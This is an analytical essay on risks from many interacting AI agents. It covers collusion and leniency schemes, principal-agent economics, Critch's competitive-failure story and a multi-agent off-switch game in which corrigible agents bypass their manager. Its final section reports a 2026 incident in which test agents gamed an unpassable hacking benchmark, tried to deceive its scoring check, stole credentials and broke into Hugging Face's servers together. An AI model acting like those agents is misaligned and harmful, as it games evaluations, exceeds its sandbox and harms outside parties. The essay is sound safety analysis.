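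The pressure to confess grows with the number of members in a secret agreement. For example, an agreement might earn each member 10 if it stays secret, but cost each silent member 50 in fines if another confesses. A member that confesses first gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance that somebody else confesses, staying silent is worth 10(1 − p) − 50p on average, which is more than zero only if p is below one in six. If members decide independently, this means that in a group of ten, each of the other nine must have less than about a 2% chance of confessing. In a group of 1,000, the chance for each must be below about one in 5,500.

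Idowu and colleagues suggest similar rules for platforms on which AI agents trade or work together. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records would avoid any penalty, and later informers would get smaller reductions. They also describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee for AI systems that set prices. The platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts its price for any income it loses if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. If the sellers believe this, each has an incentive to cut first, so prices fall immediately and the platform never has to pay.

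Several features of leniency programs for humans work badly for AI agents. A company usually remains the same company after breaking the law, but a developer can reset, copy or slightly retrain an agent, and the new version may start with a clean record. A human informer can hand over emails and minutes, whereas an agent's accusation may rest on calculations that nobody can read. An agent might therefore invent charges against a competitor, or several might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Some agents may have nothing to confess, because they learned by trial and error to keep prices high and contain no representation of an agreement.

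Rules about who meets whom and what each participant can see may transfer more easily to AI systems. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others seeing it in time to respond. New entrants can also help. France's three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to launch budget brands. Idowu and colleagues propose hiding some information from AI agents, changing their partners, and mixing models from different developers. They cite Keppo and colleagues (2025), who found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms varied.

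Such rules probably need enforcement. In one simulated market, instructing the agents not to collude made no reliable difference, while a system of enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. But safeguards can interfere with one another. Restricting communication between agents makes it harder for them to collude, but also harder to cooperate on useful work or report a plot.

None of this gives much protection against instances that share an aim. An instance must care about its own reward or punishment to become an informer, and one that cares only about the shared aim may accept being switched off if the plot goes ahead without it. The leniency example also depends on independent choices, and copies don't choose independently if each can predict that the others will stay silent.

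### Gradual progress, competition and law

The economist Robin Hanson trusted the way economies already work more than special arrangements for AI. He had long argued against the idea that one small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's 2019 account, he noted that most innovation has consisted of small improvements spread across many industries and places. People share and combine these improvements, so even the biggest inventions have benefited most of the world. If AI develops the same way, a system that misbehaves will face many others that are nearly as capable.

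Hanson considered Christiano's scenario a form of the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for decades. It arises when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and has different interests. A homeowner who can't judge whether a roof needs replacing has this problem with a roofer. As a result, the agent usually charges too much or works too little, but the principal rarely loses everything.

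Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child would on average do worse with a cleverer agent, or with cleverer agents to choose from. Competition and law help to explain why, since both can protect a child who doesn't understand the accounts. An agent who charges too much can lose the job to a rival, and one who steals can end up in court.

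The history of child kings also shows the limits of these protections. Edward V of England was twelve when he came to the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard became Lord Protector, had him declared illegitimate and took the crown within three months, and the boy was never seen in public again. Competition and law could do little for Edward once Richard was strong enough to decide what the law was. AI systems would be in a position similar to Richard's if they ran the police, the courts' records and the businesses that might replace those systems.

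Researchers later found that economic models of principals and agents rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the results. Another objection was that Hanson had asked how dangerous AI agents would be on average, when one powerful agent might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Dispersed progress partly answers this objection, since one bad system would face many comparable ones. But as with Drexler's critics, the answer is much weaker if the systems all go bad together.

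Hanson also doubted that AI risk deserved much effort yet. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that people would know more about the problem later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime. That argument is weaker now that companies run large fleets of agents. Waiting also works only if people learn enough from early failures before one happens that they can't recover from.

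### Copying the strategies of a misaligned minority

Even if some misaligned systems manage to work together, people might still be safe if most systems were on their side. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano named the idea behind this hope after an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, since an extra mark never hurts a player. Both would then win, which is impossible.

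Christiano assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that gains a similar amount of "flexible influence". He meant influence, such as money or computing power, that people can use for many purposes. If misaligned systems control a tenth of the world's resources and invest in chip factories because these are the most profitable investment, aligned systems can do the same. The misaligned systems then keep about a tenth of the total, and people can decide later what to do with the rest.

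Systems that serve people can't safely copy some strategies that a misaligned system might use, such as releasing a disease that kills people but leaves computers running. They could develop vaccines and protective equipment instead, but this uses resources that the attacker can spend on something else.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised the more general problem in the comments that aligned systems may be worse at competing if they are corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction. A corrigible system respects its user's wishes even when the user is making a mistake, and the user may not understand a complicated plan well enough to approve it. A misaligned system can act without waiting for approval. Even a modest disadvantage could matter in the long run. If misaligned systems start with a tenth of all resources and grow them by 10% a year, while everyone else's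 grow by 5%, they will have half of the total after about 47 years.

Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose the plan. The user could just tell the AI to gain flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, and the AI could work out the best way. Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described corrigible systems as pursuing much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to show the systems were safe and on broad ones to show they could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described a step in training, and that the finished system would do what its user would want after careful reflection. Another participant was still confused, and listed six things that "short-term" or "long-term" preferences could mean.

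They disagree mainly about whether an AI system can pursue a broad goal as effectively as a misaligned one while still letting people stop it. Christiano also worried about a problem that better alignment methods would not solve. People might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and the share of resources held by misaligned AI would then grow without any conflict.

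The assumption also implies only that people can keep the share of influence that they and their aligned systems start with. That share could be nearly all of the influence if faults are independent. But if most of the systems share a fault, people start with the smaller share, and they would keep only that even if they copied the other side's strategy perfectly.

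## The view that systems safe alone can be unsafe together

On the third view, AI systems acting together can do serious harm even if each one is sound and has passed thorough tests. The first two views instead attribute the danger to faulty systems, and differ on whether there will be sound systems to stop the faulty ones.

### What a test of one system leaves out

Supporters of this view think the safety of AI systems, like that of medicines, does not compose. A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being nut-free composes, for example, because a dish made only from nut-free ingredients is nut-free. But nitrates, which relieve chest pain, and sildenafil (Viagra), which treats impotence, are each safe for most patients, yet taking them together can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure.

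*The AI risk repository* (2024) has a category for networks of agents that may be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". A review of safety tests, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), says that nobody can predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents from tests of single agents. This is probably too strong. If a test shows that an agent obeys instructions hidden in the messages it receives, we can guess that a bad instruction will spread through a group of such agents. But the test won't show how far it will spread or what the group will do next.

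Developers publish few tests of groups of AI systems. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, looked for such tests in system cards, the reports that developers release about a new model's abilities and risks. He found only Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Developers cannot test every combination, because a hundred models form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the results also depend on which tools the agents have and which agents can talk to each other.

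Attackers have already exploited this gap. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, which they then gave to separate Claude agents. Checking any one task reveals little wrong, because the harm is visible only in the whole plan. People with bad intentions put this group of agents together, but the third view also covers groups that go wrong without anyone intending it.

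### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with more than 40 contributors, is the broadest survey of such failures. It sorts them by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance. They trained another on Indian rules, which in their data required pulling over to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how two models could each follow the rules they were trained on and still block an ambulance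 together. It doesn't indicate how often real systems would miscoordinate, because the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules.

Conflict means that agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This helps the user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can find a table. In the GovSim experiment, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Fifteen models took part, and even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

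Making each assistant more faithful to its user does not solve the restaurant problem and might make it worse. Hammond and colleagues argue that this is generally true, because agents that faithfully serve different people inherit those people's conflicts. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, since more capable agents may also be better at pursuing selfish aims.

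Their example of collusion, or unwanted cooperation, comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%.

Hammond and colleagues include only risks that arise from having several agents and leave out nearly all the benefits. Drexler hoped for some of these benefits, such as greater robustness and new ways to make single systems safer. The survey therefore shows that groups can fail in additional ways, but it can't show whether a world with more agents is more dangerous overall.

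### Seven risk factors

The same report describes seven conditions that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' goals. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | agents know different things and can't or won't share them | two agents hide what price they would accept, and a sale that suits both falls through |
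| Network effects | a small change to one agent or connection alters the whole group | agents copy a wrong figure from one another until it seems well supported |
| Selection pressures | training or customers favour harmful behaviour | customers choose the agents that bargain hardest, so aggressive agents spread |
| Destabilising dynamics | agents keep reacting to one another's reactions | trading programs sell because prices fall, which makes prices fall further |
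| Commitment and trust | agents can't make promises that others believe | two agents would gain by sharing data, but neither will go first |
| Emergent agency | the group has abilities or goals that no member has | agents each write a harmless piece of code, and the pieces form a working attack |
| Multi-agent security | connections give attackers new ways in | a hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to agents that trust it |

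In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. The fall ended soon after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Interrupting the trading programs' reactions was enough to stop the fall, and nobody had to repair the programs.

### Companies that obey their boards

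A market is harder to pause if the whole economy depends on it. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies competing to sell software that helps managers and later replaces them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade more and more with each other, until together they can operate without human workers or suppliers.

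At first people benefit from cheap, plentiful goods, and workers replaced by machines retire on generous terms. But the companies do business too quickly for regulators to follow, and courts see no harm to consumers. Board members can't tell whether their companies are still serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people are sure that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

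Critch told the story in several versions, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, so the stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. Critch thought competitive pressure would push events toward that ending no matter who took which step, and he called this kind of pressure a robust agent-agnostic process.

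Critch gave the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Critch thought that, similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, while reducing competitive pressure could change what all the companies do. He considered both approaches valuable.

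### Whether aligned systems would warn their owners

Christiano thought the systems in this story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Competition explains why companies produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't explain why the proceeds stop reaching the people who own them. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell its board and ask for help, because the disaster would be just as bad for its own aims. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. On this view, ordinary alignment research would prevent the disaster.

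Critch replied that the boards would have ended these conversations. At first, regular meetings keep the AI chief executive close to the board's wishes. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

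Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. An AI that makes 99.99% of its decisions the way its owners want still gets about 100 wrong in every million. Christiano answered that a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want. But he accepted that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining with one another.

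Another participant suggested that the two disagreed about how much work the meetings involve. If a few people could fix the system in a couple of days, it has drifted only slightly, and competition is stopping them from fixing it. If correcting it would take a large part of the effort that went into training it, the system was badly misaligned to begin with.

### Illustration 4: when an honest warning changes nothing

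Part of this dispute is about the definition of "misaligned". The practical disagreement is about whether an honest warning would change the boards' decisions, and that depends on how many companies there are.

Suppose a company always does better by 2 if it drops its meetings, because it can move faster. This gain comes at its rivals' expense, so if every company drops its meetings, nobody gets ahead. They would also face a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. If only some companies drop their meetings, the risk is proportionally lower.

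With n companies, each one that drops its meetings adds 10%/n to the risk, and so adds 100/n to its own expected loss. It gains from dropping them if

100/n < 2, or n > 50.

With two companies, dropping the meetings would add 50 to a company's own expected loss and gain it only 2, so both keep them. With 1,000 companies, dropping the meetings adds only 0.1 to a company's own expected loss, so all of them do it. Each then has an expected loss of 100 and no advantage. Even if their AI systems explained all of this truthfully, a board that cares only about its own company would make the same choice. A warning would help if the companies could make a binding agreement or if a government could impose one.

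A third participant expected governments to do so. The United States, its allies and China together produced around two-fifths of world output, and they had regulated companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that they too would die. A few governments could also bargain more easily than a thousand boards, and could slow down without smaller rivals overtaking them. He thought great powers probably wouldn't knowingly take enormous risks, but admitted that they might, and that his argument would be weaker if AI let small firms or countries catch up. Critch was less confident. He put the chance of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

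Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Competition between AI developers or states was among the five most severe of 24 risks. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars of damage, if nobody took further measures. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they put the chance at about 7%, one of the largest reductions in the survey. The experts were judging a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, so their answers support Critch's concern about competition but not the particular outcome he describes.

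### When one system accepts an off switch

Critch's story is difficult to check because it says little about what any single system decides. The third view can be much more precise about corrigibility, for which there is a simple mathematical model. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An AI system has a plan, and a person can approve it or switch the system off. The system has three options:

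- Act: carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person.
- Wait: let the person decide.
- Off: switch itself off.

The person and the system both get u, the value of the plan, if it goes ahead, and 0 if it doesn't. The system therefore has the same goal as the person, but it is unsure what u is. The person knows u but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

Suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that the plan gains 10 and a 40% chance that it loses 10. Acting is worth 2 on average. If the person never errs, only good plans go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong choice in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. A system that is 90% sure of its plan would wait only if the person errs less than 10% of the time. So the system defers to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis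 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that deferring depends on how confident the system is in its own judgement and in the person's.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact rule for a system whose belief about u is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Mathematicians write this as N(μ, σ²). The person approves the plan with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where β measures human error. With β = 1, the person approves a plan worth 3 in 95% of cases but a plan worth 0.1 in only 52%, so most mistakes happen when little is at stake. The system waits if

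|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

If the system's uncertainty σ and the human error β are both 1, the system waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, the system is confident enough to act, and if μ is lower, it switches itself off. Doubling σ raises the limit from 0.5 to 2, while doubling β lowers it to 0.25.

To see where the rule comes from, compare waiting with acting. They differ only if the person stops the plan, which gains −u. Since this happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(u/β)), the advantage of waiting is the average of

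−u/(1 + e^(u/β)) = e^(−u/2β) × −u/(e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)).

Multiplying a bell curve by e^(−u/2β) rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/2β. The remaining fraction has opposite values at u and −u, so the positive and negative contributions cancel if the shifted curve is centred on zero. This happens when μ = σ²/2β, where the system is indifferent between waiting and acting. If μ is lower, the harm the person prevents outweighs the value lost when the person stops good plans by mistake.

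Even a single system may not always defer to humans. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues in which private information leads an aligned system to resist being switched off.

### Illustration 5: two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own AI agent, and one marketing manager oversees both. If only one campaign runs, the firm's profit is u₁ for the first or u₂ for the second. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

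Both agents aim to maximize the firm's profit. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The manager knows the true profits but errs with β = 1. Each agent would wait if the other were switched off, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

The table shows the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

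| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents start by waiting. Agent 1 expects a profit of 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it launches its campaign. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it launches too. Agent 1's expected profit is then −0.10, and going back to waiting would lower it to −0.18.

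This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can now improve its result by changing only its own choice. It is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't choose at random. Both agents expect to do worse than if they both waited. Agent 1 expects −0.10 instead of 0.39, and agent 2 expects 0.10 instead of 0.40.

Each agent bypasses the manager to avoid being the only one that waits. If agent 2 acts and agent 1 waits, the manager can only choose between running campaign 2 alone and running both. By agent 1's estimate, campaign 2 alone would be the worst result, and agent 1 can't rely on the manager to avoid it. With β = 1, when two options differ by 0.4, the manager picks the better one only 60% of the time. Agent 1 can rule out the worst result by launching its own campaign, and agent 2 has the same reason to launch.

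The two agents disagree about which campaign is better, and each bypasses the manager to protect the firm from the other's campaign. If they agreed, they would not both act, because the agent with the worse campaign would have no reason to insist on running it. They are not colluding. They send no messages, have no loyalty to each other and share the manager's goal, so a monitor that looks for secret messages or hidden goals would find nothing.

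### When the problem disappears

Now suppose that each campaign has its own budget and customers, so the profit from running both is u₁ + u₂. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would wait alone also wait together in this case. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's three options, so it can't change which is best. The manager's errors don't change this either, because when campaign 2 is already running, the manager compares u₁ + u₂ with u₂, and the difference is u₁, as it would be with only one campaign. The proof works for any number of agents and doesn't require their beliefs to follow a bell curve.

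If the profits don't simply add up, the single-agent test applies to each agent's marginal contribution, which is the difference its action makes when the other agent is already acting. For agent 1, this is the profit from both campaigns minus the profit from campaign 2 alone. The agent waits if its contribution passes the test. In the advertising example, agent 1's campaign takes money away from campaign 2, so agent 1 contributes 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

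This rule lets us calculate how strongly the agents must disagree before both act. Suppose each agent expects m from its own campaign and −m from the other's. Agent 1's contribution then has a mean of 0.4 × 2m = 0.8m and a variance of 0.4² × 2 = 0.32. Since β is 1, the limit for waiting is half the variance.

| | Mean contribution | Limit for waiting | Acts if m is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, if the other is off | m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
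| Agent 1, if agent 2 acts | 0.8m | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2, if agent 1 acts | 1.2m | 0.36 | 0.3 |

Both agents acting is therefore an equilibrium whenever m is above 0.3, even though each agent alone would wait for any m up to 0.5. The problem thus arises well below the original example's value of 0.48, at which the agents were almost ready to act anyway. Both waiting may also be an equilibrium over part of the range above 0.3. Agrawal and colleagues found beliefs for which either outcome is stable, so what happens depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

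A more reliable manager would also help, because all three thresholds in the last column are inversely proportional to β. With m at 0.48, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to act once β falls below 0.625. The manager would then pick the better of two options that differ by 0.4 about 65% of the time instead of 60%. This small improvement in human judgement would not be enough if the agents disagreed more strongly.

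Agents can also fail to wait even when they agree. Suppose both agents expect each action to be worth 0.4, and the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. Either agent would wait if alone, but if the other acts, the bonus raises its own contribution to 0.55, so it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining the values, and conclude that such failures are the normal case and additive values the exception. They leave the supporting plots to a longer version of the paper. They prove that such failures exist, but not that they are common among real systems.

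### What the model leaves out

The examples of failure involve only two agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. Each agent knows that the other disagrees but doesn't revise its own estimate. If each gave the other's opinion as much weight as its own, both would expect the two campaigns to earn nothing on average, and both would wait. Real agents could often compare their evidence before acting, though they might also misrepresent it to get their way.

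The model also assumes that an agent can bypass the manager and that waiting has no downside. If agents can't bypass the off switch, their preferences matter much less. If waiting causes delays, even a single agent has more reason to act. The model also doesn't cover agents that answer to different people, where conflicts of interest would add to differences in belief.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an earlier model with a compatible result. Two agents both want what a human wants, but they can come into conflict because they may have different beliefs about what that is. In some of the paper's examples, agents become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less reliable, which is the opposite of what happens in the one-agent game. It is therefore risky to predict a group's behaviour from intuitions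 about one agent.

Both results are theoretical. Language models don't normally choose between options by calculating expected profits, and no experiment has yet shown that real agents bypass a manager for the reason in the advertising example. Anderson cites the result in discussing the incidents of 2026. It shows that individually corrigible agents can form a system that isn't corrigible, but it doesn't show that this caused the incidents.

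Some remedies follow from the model. With separate budgets, the campaigns' profits would add together, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest letting the agents move in turn, so that the first can show that it is willing to wait. In the advertising example, this works only if agent 1 goes first. If agent 1 waits, agent 2's best response is to wait too, since it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from acting. If agent 2 goes first and waits, agent 1 acts, which leaves agent 2 with 0.03. Agent 2 can foresee this and expects 0.10 if it acts, so it acts, and agent 1 does the same.

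## Whether separate systems join forces without being told to

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart broke into another company's systems together, though nobody had told them to cooperate. Until then, the dispute over whether AI systems would join forces had rested mostly on theory and small experiments. The attack shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale within days. But these agents were unusually likely to do so, because nearly all were copies of one model and many had the same reason to cheat.

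Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. For METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records of about 1,300 agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. AI agents did most of the reading for them, using a model that had taken part in the attack. The records include the reasoning that each agent wrote out as it worked, which is the best evidence of why the agents acted as they did, although a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour.

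### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task describes a weakness in a piece of software, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a secret code called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, each on its own isolated virtual computer. Some had budgets large enough to work for days. OpenAI had switched off several of the safeguards its public models have, to measure the most the models could do.

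About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that for 30% to 40% of the target programs, the weakness given in the task description can't be used to retrieve the flag. They didn't intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. Agents given these tasks had no honest way to pass. OpenAI found that agents still rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier methods as they put more reasoning into the task.

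### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI started the test on the evening of 7 July, a day after wiping an earlier message board without recognising its importance. By the next afternoon, some agents were again leaving each other messages on an internal service they all used.

The board that mattered began that night, when an agent with an impossible task concluded that the weakness it had to use was no help and posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the message and worked out how to post their own. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board apparently didn't realise it had inspired the others, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

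Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the flag was correct, so every agent could now have passed by submitting it. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on how an agent got the flag. They assumed that OpenAI used this check too, and spent the next few days trying to defeat it.

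On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could continue the work. The new agent became the board's main organiser for a time and directed other agents to look for ways to pass off a stolen flag as an honest solution.

Some agents thought they might find clues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might hold records of other test runs. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working login credentials for several Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others. Early the next day, the same agent found a weakness in the company's servers that exposed private data. A second agent repeated the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in.

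That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. OpenAI reported that the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face's computers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these runs, though they don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

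Roughly 1,200 agents used the board in these five days, and they sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. The 700 attackers made up more than half of these agents. The participation rate is most informative for the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, because all of them had the opportunity to join. More than 90% did, though some may have helped only briefly.

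That figure excludes any agent that looked at the board and quickly left, as well as the great majority of agents, which never found it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them ever used the board.

### How the agents organised themselves

The organiser that had inherited the founder's notes sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to 5% two days later. Agents often passed part of their work to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originally came from this organiser.

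It mainly directed the attempts to deceive the scoring program, and didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents led that attack, including the one that had first run commands on the company's servers. They divided the work into jobs and assigned agents to each. New organisers appeared as the work changed, so removing one would probably have achieved little.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim a job, post a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto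 a riskier plan, heard nothing, and went ahead.

Nobody designed these rules in advance, and they spread unevenly. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none ever did. About five hours later, a second agent found the main page of the board too crowded and apparently came up with the same idea independently. Agents working on the same task began to use its mailbox, and the practice then spread.

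On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check who sent them. At least 19 agents adopted signatures within hours and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures only help if recipients check them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

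Being copies of one model may have helped the agents coordinate. The founder's first message was so short and technical that an outsider would struggle to understand it, yet other agents often understood such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared much unspoken context because they ran the same or similar models and had similar tasks. This supports the argument that copies can coordinate more easily than strangers, although these agents also exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

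The agents still quarrelled. One found that somebody had changed a shared file despite a hold on it, suspected recklessness or malice, and set out to reverse the change. Another complained that a peer's programs were blocking its team's work and that the peer had ignored requests to pause. Several agents made confident but wrong predictions, and others changed their plans because of them. This disorder slowed the group but didn't prevent the attack, so AI systems may not need to cooperate smoothly to do serious harm together.

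### Agents that risked their own task

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own run, to give the group information that no agent could have obtained alone. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it never saw how the scoring program worked. But it could arrange for a message to reach the board after it stopped. This might interfere with the scoring and make the agent fail, and it did not benefit the agent. The organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents whose budgets had nearly run out.

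Some volunteers were never heard from again. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try something that might crash its computer beyond repair. The volunteer announced the experiment and sent no more messages, and within ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but it seems to have given in.

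Agents often argued that they had "nothing left to lose". Those that had already seen the flag the shortcut had produced called themselves "poisoned". They believed the scoring program would find the flag in their records and disqualify them however well they did afterwards. This was false, and a poisoned agent could have passed at once by submitting the flag it already had.

Other agents put their own task first. The agent that had invented the after-the-end messages prepared an ambitious experiment but removed it minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated that the experiment had perhaps more than a 20% risk of failure, while the idea could help in less than 5% of cases.

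### Illustration 6: what a sacrifice reveals

These sacrifices look like evidence that the agents cared about one another. The strength of this evidence depends on what each agent thought it was giving up.

Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing if it continues with its own task, and that an experiment would certainly end its run. The results would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or three extra passes on average. If the agent values another agent's pass at w times its own, it volunteers if

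3w > q.

If an agent has a 30% chance of passing, it volunteers only if w is above 0.1, meaning it values another agent's success at more than a tenth of its own. If its chance is 0.3%, w only has to be above 0.001. If it is certain to fail, any w above zero is enough.

Most of the known volunteers had little budget left or thought they were poisoned, so their q was close to zero. One that still had a very large budget hesitated longer. The others told it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed after reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how much it would have given up for the others if it had expected to pass.

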